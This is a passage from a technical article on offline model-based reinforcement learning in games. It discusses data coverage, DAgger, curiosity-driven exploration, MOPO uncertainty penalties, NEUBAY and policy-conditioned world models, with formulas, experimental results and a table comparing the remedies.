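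The equilibrium data mixed several equilibria, which made imitation less useful than one might expect. The first player might hold out for most of the items in one equilibrium, and the second player might do so in another. If both players imitate the mixture, both may hold out and fail to reach a deal. Mixing equilibrium policies is harmless in a zero-sum game, but in other games the mixture may not be an equilibrium.

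### Why the most accurate model did not win

Nguyen and Wellman found that runs with more disagreement between the networks clearly tended to have larger errors in the predicted payoffs. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning of error, but it can miss some errors because four networks trained on the same records can all be wrong in the same way.

Moderate penalties gave the lowest regret, although the more cautious settings mentioned earlier were more accurate. With 1,000 random games, regret was 3.25 without penalties. With α starting at 0.2, it was 2.26 for λ = 2, 2.12 for λ = 4 and 3.75 for λ = 6, so the strongest of these penalties was worse than no penalty.

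The accuracy score covers only the policies the method has found. A heavy penalty confines the search to familiar play, where predictions are easy, so the search can miss better policies. In an extreme case, two players never accept an offer. A model can predict perfectly that both will earn nothing, but either player could gain by accepting a reasonable offer, so their regret is high.

### When random play is wasteful

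Random data gave the best model-based results in two-player poker and the worst in bargaining, probably mainly because the games differ in size. The datasets also differed, as the bargaining data mixed five equilibria, which made them more varied than records of a single one.

In a game of two moves with four choices each, random players need 54 games on average to play all 16 lines. The model then covers the whole game, and a solver can use it to find optimal play. In the 12-move game, about one random game in 2,048 follows any of the 8,191 lines that unilateral coverage requires. Random players would need about 161 million games on average to play all 8,191.

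A better approach is to have one player follow its equilibrium policy while the other moves at random, and to swap their roles in half the games. This takes about 79,000 games on average.

Random bargaining also often fails to produce a deal. If the pool has two items of each type, there are 27 possible offers. A random player who treats acceptance as one more option accepts about once in 28 turns, so roughly 70% of games end without a deal. Those games contain no information about what a division of the items is worth.

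Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, criticise unilateral coverage as circular because the ideal data again depend on an unknown equilibrium policy. They instead require the data to cover one-player deviations from a known reference policy, so a researcher can check the coverage in advance. Like Zhang, Chen and Jiang, they study games in which players each choose once, at the same time, and they penalise players for departing from the reference policy.

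Their guarantee weakens as the altered game approaches the original one, because it contains a factor of e^(ηm), where m is the number of players and a larger η means a smaller penalty. With two players, rewards between 0 and 1, and η = 10, the penalty is 0.14 for a player who always picks one of four moves that the reference policy chooses equally often, and the factor is already about 485 million.

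The circularity matters less once a method has proposed a pair of policies. Researchers can then check whether the records contain the one-player deviations from that pair, and the difference between the pessimistic lower and upper values gives an upper bound on the pair's exploitability without any new games. In large games, though, the records will usually be too incomplete for this. Nguyen and Wellman consider it generally infeasible to verify from a fixed dataset that a proposed solution is a true equilibrium, so they look for the candidate most likely to have low regret.

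## What narrows the gap?

Giving the model both players' moves stops it from mistaking the opponent's habits for rules of the game, but it doesn't add positions that the training players rarely reached. Researchers can record those positions if they can still play the real game; otherwise, they have to make the planner or the model account for the missing data.

### Collecting data where the current policy goes

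A planner often steers towards positions where its model is wrong. Ross and Bagnell let it do so and record what happens. They adapted DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), a method for imitating experts, to the learning of models. Starting from an initial model, it repeats three steps:

1. Plan the best policy in the current model.
2. Collect new data from the real system, half from a fixed source of exploration, such as an expert's play, and half from the policy just planned.
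3. Add the new data to all the earlier data and refit the model.

If the model wrongly predicts that a losing move wins, the policy that plans with it plays the move and loses, and the lost game goes into the next training set.

To see what this guarantees, let e_π be the model's average error under the visitation distribution of policy π. Suppose the planner finds the policy π̂ that does best in the model. Compared with any other policy π′, its loss in the real system is at most

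$$\text{loss} \le \tfrac{M}{2}\,(e_{\hat\pi} + e_{\pi'})$$

where M depends on the length of the task and the range of rewards. Both errors count because the model may overrate π̂ or underrate π′.

Fitting a model once to a fixed batch controls only e_ν, the error on the exploration data. If C_π is the density ratio between policy π and those data, then e_π is at most C_π e_ν, and the bound becomes ½M(C_π̂ + C_π′)e_ν. As explained earlier, C_π̂ can be enormous.

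In DAgger, half of each round's data come from π̂ itself, so the average error on that round's data is e = ½(e_ν + e_π̂). Since C_π′ is at least 1,

$$e_{\hat\pi} + e_{\pi'} \le e_{\hat\pi} + C_{\pi'}e_\nu \le 2C_{\pi'}e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \text{loss} \le M\,C_{\pi'}\,e$$

The unknown ratio C_π̂ no longer appears. The error e is measured on data that the model had not yet been trained on when the planner used it, so the model could still predict poorly in a single round. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a fitting method whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best single model for all the data. Their guarantee covers the best policy from any round, or a random mixture of the policies from all rounds, but not necessarily the last policy.

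The ratio C_π′ remains, and it is still 4,096 if π′ is the six-move line from the earlier example and the exploration data come from random play. Ross and Bagnell advise exploring the states that good policies visit. With a single batch of data, however, uniform exploration is often the safest choice because the planner might end up in any state.

The helicopter experiments show why exploration has to continue. An older method used expert data only in the first round and then collected data only from its own policies. It improved at first but levelled off. DAgger kept adding exploration data and eventually hovered better than the expert controller.

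DAgger can still fail if no available model fits the combined data, but the training error then stays high, so the problem is visible. By contrast, a model fitted to one batch can have a low training error and still lead to poor control.

Games add a difficulty that the helicopter did not have. If the model wrongly predicts that a refutation is harmless, and the same model is used to plan both players' moves, planning will not favour the refutation for the opponent. The losing move then keeps winning in the new data too. The correction has to come from the exploration half or from an outside opponent. Dyna-PSRO, which retrains its model on the games of each new policy, could have the same problem.

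Old data can also make a model less accurate for the current policy. *Live in the Moment* (2022) reports that a model fitted to the data of all past policies had a high error on new data from the current one, even after training had converged. It proposes giving more weight to data like the current policy's. That suits a program that only needs to improve its latest policy, but a game-playing program may later meet an opponent who plays like one of the program's early versions.

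### Collecting data where the model is wrong

Researchers can look for a world model's errors directly instead of waiting for a planner to run into them. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) studied a model that predicts video from actions. They call a prediction a hallucination if it looks plausible but differs from what would really happen. They trained the model on 200 simulated tasks, including robot control and arcade games, and held out ten more.

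They tested three warning signs that require no knowledge of the right answer:

- The model turns its predicted frame into an image and back into its internal code, and the code changes a lot.
- The prediction keeps shifting during the steps in which the model refines it.
- Repeating the prediction with different random noise gives different results.

Busy scenes raised all three measures, so Hansen and Wang divided them by the amount of motion. On 9,000 held-out sequences, each measure had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with how badly the rollout went.

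They also checked how often each measure ranked a failure above a sound prediction, where guessing would score 0.5. For failures in which the model ignored the action, the three measures scored 0.87 to 0.89, compared with 0.80 for the amount of motion alone. For rollouts that did worse than repeating the last frame, the measures scored 0.92 to 0.94, but motion alone scored 0.93. The number of training frames for the task scored only 0.60 and 0.53 on these two kinds of failure, so the amount of data is a poor guide to coverage.

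Hansen and Wang then collected 50 episodes for each held-out task in several ways and fine-tuned the model on each set. To collect the "curiosity" data, a planner tried action sequences in the model, chose the one with the largest predicted error (the first warning sign), and carried out part of it in the real simulator before planning again. The table shows rollout quality in decibels relative to repeating the last frame, and the score of a planner using the model, from 0 to 1. Random actions score 0.118.

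| Data added | Rollout quality | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | −12.52 | 0.276 |
| No actions | +0.66 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | +2.66 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | +3.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert | +2.84 | 0.362 |
| Human play | +3.89 | 0.362 |
| All five sources | +4.02 | 0.390 |

Random data greatly improved the predictions but made the planner worse. Hansen and Wang point out that the tasks have goals, so planning depends mainly on a narrow set of situations that random actions may seldom reach. Curiosity-driven data raised the score by 18% without needing an expert. The combined set did best, but it presumably contained five times as many episodes. Each score comes from only three episodes per task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

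The ranking of the models also depended on the test policy here. On a test set that was half expert and half human play, the model trained on human play predicted better than the one trained on expert data. When Hansen and Wang tested on expert episodes alone, the order reversed, with +2.64 for the model trained on expert data and +2.20 for the one trained on human play.

Curiosity works only if the warning sign distinguishes what the model has not learned from what is random. A perfect model of a dice game should give different results each time, so a player guided by the third measure would keep going back to roll the dice. In a joint-system model, an unpredictable opponent would have the same effect. The experiments did not test this because they had no strategic opponent. Curiosity also had mixed results in the Push-T robot task described earlier.

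Hansen and Wang improved rollouts on the 200 training tasks by 0.88 decibels without new data by sampling every task equally often. Their original training had favoured tasks with long episodes. The change did not improve rollouts on the held-out tasks, which had no training data to rebalance.

### Distrusting the model where data are thin

When no more data can be collected, a planner can at least avoid relying on doubtful predictions. MOPO, a method from Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward wherever the model may be wrong. They derived the penalty for tasks that never end, but the argument also works for a game of H moves with one final result between −1 and +1.

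Let d̂_h^π be the visitation distribution of policy π inside the model, and V_{h+1}(s′) the real value of the next state. The second form of the value error mentioned earlier is

$$\hat V(\pi) - V(\pi) = \sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_h^{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{s'}\big(\hat T(s'\mid s,a)-T(s'\mid s,a)\big)V_{h+1}(s')\Big]$$

Suppose u(s,a) is never smaller than the share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states. Real values lie between −1 and +1, so the inner sum is never larger than 2u(s,a). With λ = 2, this gives

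$$V(\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi) - \lambda U(\pi), \qquad U(\pi)=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1} \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \hat d_h^{\pi}}[u(s,a)]$$

The right-hand side is the expected result in the model if every move earns the penalised reward r̃ = r̂ − λu, where r̂ is the predicted reward. A planner that maximises this expected result therefore maximises a lower bound on the real result.

The model can also underrate a policy by at most λU(π). Combining the two limits shows that the planner's choice π̂ satisfies, for every policy π,

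$$V(\hat\pi) \ge V(\pi) - 2\lambda U(\pi)$$

U should be small for the training policy, so π̂ should perform at least about as well as that policy. π̂ can also match a much better policy if the model is accurate for the states and actions that the better policy visits.

The true error is unknown, so Yu and colleagues estimate it with an *ensemble*, several networks trained separately on the same data. Each network predicts an average and a standard deviation for the next state and reward, and u is the largest of these standard deviations. Other methods, such as COffeE-PSRO, instead use the disagreement between the networks' predictions. Networks that start from different random weights tend to make similar predictions where the data has many examples and to differ elsewhere.

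Either estimate may be smaller than the real error, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has no theoretical guarantee. *UNIQ* (2026) adds that the scale of disagreement depends on the task, so it calibrates the penalty for each task.

In 2020, Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on simulated robots that learn to run or hop. It scored higher than the same method without a penalty on 11 of 12 datasets. Using records of a robot that had learned only to run, it also trained the robot to jump while running. It scored 4,017 on this task, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 without the penalty. It did less well when all the data came from one half-trained policy. On one such dataset, it scored 17.8 on a scale where an expert scores 100, while a method that used no model and stayed close to the recorded policy scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that the actions in these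 data varied too little.

### When caution rules out the best move

Suppose a player has a familiar move that draws and an unfamiliar one that wins. For the unfamiliar move, the model predicts an 80% chance of a win and a 20% chance of a loss, a value of 0.6. This prediction puts 20% of the probability on the wrong result if the move wins and 80% if it loses. The records do not show which is true, so a safe u has to be 0.8. For the familiar move, let u be 0.01.

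With λ = 2, the penalised values are −1 for the unfamiliar move and −0.02 for the familiar one, so the player chooses the familiar move and settles for a draw. Any λ above about 0.76 leads to the same choice. If the unfamiliar move had been a trap, the same penalty would have prevented a loss.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* questions whether penalties are always the right response. In its simplest experiment, an agent chooses 100 times between two options, but the training data cover only one, which gives an average reward of 0.5. A large enough penalty makes the agent choose the familiar option every time. A Bayesian agent instead treats each model in the ensemble as a possible world and learns a policy that does well on average across them. It tries the unfamiliar option briefly and then keeps whichever seems better. This loses a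 little reward when the unfamiliar option is worse and gains a lot when it is better.

The full method, NEUBAY, uses imagined rollouts of 64 to 512 steps. Such methods add up predicted rewards during the rollout and estimate the value of everything after it. That estimate is often too high, but its weight shrinks as the rollout gets longer. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, the estimate's weight is 95% after five steps and about 8% after 256. Without a penalty, short rollouts led to severe overestimates.

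NEUBAY performed about as well as the leading cautious methods across 33 datasets and achieved the best reported results on seven. On the more realistic tasks, it did best with low-quality data and with medium-quality data of moderate coverage. It still uses some caution, stopping a rollout when the networks disagree too much. It also needs a chance to learn from mistakes at test time. Losing one game by trying an unfamiliar move matters little in a match of 100, but the risk may not be worth taking in a single decisive game.

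Other recent methods keep the penalty but change how they apply it. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises uncertainty inside a trusted region and ends the rollout as soon as it leaves that region. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalties need careful tuning and may restrict exploration once real play resumes. It therefore trains a range of policies from optimistic to pessimistic and chooses among them based on the current state.

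*SAMBO-RL* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces the uncertainty penalty with two corrections to the reward. One lowers the reward for transitions that look more like the model's output than like real records. The other raises it for departures from the training policy, because learning from old data otherwise biases the new policy towards the old one. The method estimates both corrections with classifiers, networks trained to tell two sets of examples apart. Where there are no real records, however, the first classifier has only the model's output to learn from, so it may penalise unfamiliar moves much as MOPO does.

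### Telling the model who is playing

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Policy-conditioned Environment Models are More Generalizable* that telling an environment model which policy is acting helps when the network is too small to be accurate everywhere. For example, a robot that jumps and one that walks obey the same physics but visit different states. A model that is given the robot's policy can use its limited capacity for the states that robot visits.

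In their method, an extra network reads the states and actions so far and summarises them as a list of numbers, z. The model receives z along with the current state and action. To make z describe the policy, another network p has to predict the player's action from it. Training minimises

$$-\log \hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,z_t) - \kappa \log p(a_t\mid s_t,z_t)$$

where κ sets the weight of the second task. No one has to label the records with the policies that produced them.

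For a new policy π and training policies μ₁, μ₂ and so on, Chen and colleagues bound the model's error by

$$e(\pi) \le \min_i\big\{e(\mu_i) + L\,W(\pi,\mu_i) - G(\pi,\mu_i)\big\}$$

W is the distance between the two visitation distributions, and L limits how fast the error can grow with that distance. G is the *adaptation gain*, which is how much the error under the new policy π falls when the model receives the summary for π instead of the one for the training policy μᵢ. The bound does not show that G is positive, so G was measured on a simulated running robot. It grew as the new policy moved away from the training policy, then declined.

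They also used the model to estimate the values of new policies in 11 robot and control tasks. Conditioning reduced the average error in ten of them, in one case from 0.34 to 0.08 on a scale where the policies' values range from 0 to 1. It made little difference for Ant, a four-legged robot, where the error fell from 0.49 to 0.46 on one dataset and rose from 0.46 to 0.49 on the other. Conditioning helped more when the training data was more varied.

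Part of the conditioned model's improvement comes from using a better network. In a comparison on three datasets, the error was 0.51 for the ordinary model, 0.37 for an ordinary model with the same kind of memory as the conditioned model, and 0.21 for the conditioned model. In Chen and colleagues' test of a larger network, the error fell from 0.51 to 0.26 with a larger ordinary network, and to 0.19 with conditioning. The drop to 0.26 seems to contradict their claim that a larger network alone brings no significant improvement.

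Conditioning may be more useful in a game with a hidden opponent, because a joint-system model's correct predictions depend on who is playing. Suppose the model was trained on some opponents who refute the risky move 25% of the time, making it worth 0.5, and others who refute it 60% of the time, making it worth −0.2. If the summary also describes the opponent's earlier play, the model could recognise a new opponent who refutes it 40% of the time and estimate the move's value at about 0.2.

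A perfect opponent is outside this range. The model would have to extrapolate to −1, and its training does not test whether it does so correctly. It may also fail to identify the opponent in time, since a strong player and a weak one can make the same moves until the refutation matters. For an environment model, a summary of a stronger player's style cannot replace data from positions that no training policy reached. Chen and colleagues do not expect accurate predictions for policies very different from all those in the data. *WHALE* (2024) also conditions its world model on behaviour to improve generalisation.

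Clark, Chung and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Generalization for Robust Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take almost the opposite approach and train one model to be equally accurate for every recorded player. They penalise differences between the players' average errors, which requires knowing who produced each record. On records from held-out players, their models predicted next states and rewards better, both on average and in the worst case.

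However, better predictions did not reliably lead to better policies. The penalty gave the best policy in six of nine datasets, but accuracy on held-out players was not well correlated with the policies' scores. When Clark and colleagues started imagined rollouts from states in other datasets, no setting produced a good policy, which they think was because the shift was too extreme.

### What each remedy needs

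The choice of remedy depends mostly on whether new games are possible and what the old records contain.

| Remedy | What it needs | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model both players' moves | Records that show the opponent's moves | Errors in rarely seen positions |
| DAgger | The real game in every round, and good exploration data | Nobody plays the refutation |
| Curiosity | The real game, and a reliable warning of errors | Chance or a hidden opponent looks like ignorance |
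| MOPO | Only a fixed dataset | The penalty rules out good unfamiliar moves, or is too small |
| NEUBAY | A fixed dataset, and repeated tries at test time | A single mistake may be too costly |
| Policy conditioning | A fixed dataset from varied players | The new player is unlike all of them |
| Equal accuracy for every player | A fixed dataset that shows who played | Better predictions do not give a better policy |

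None of the remedies for a fixed dataset can make up for missing opponent moves. A model can learn about a reply that nobody played only by generalising from similar positions. Access to the real game helps only if someone eventually plays the reply. Random exploration will find it in a small game. In a large game, a more promising approach is to train an opponent in the real game to beat the planned policy, and add its games to the training data. Researchers already train such opponents to estimate exploitability, and the training rewards them for finding replies that defeat the policy.
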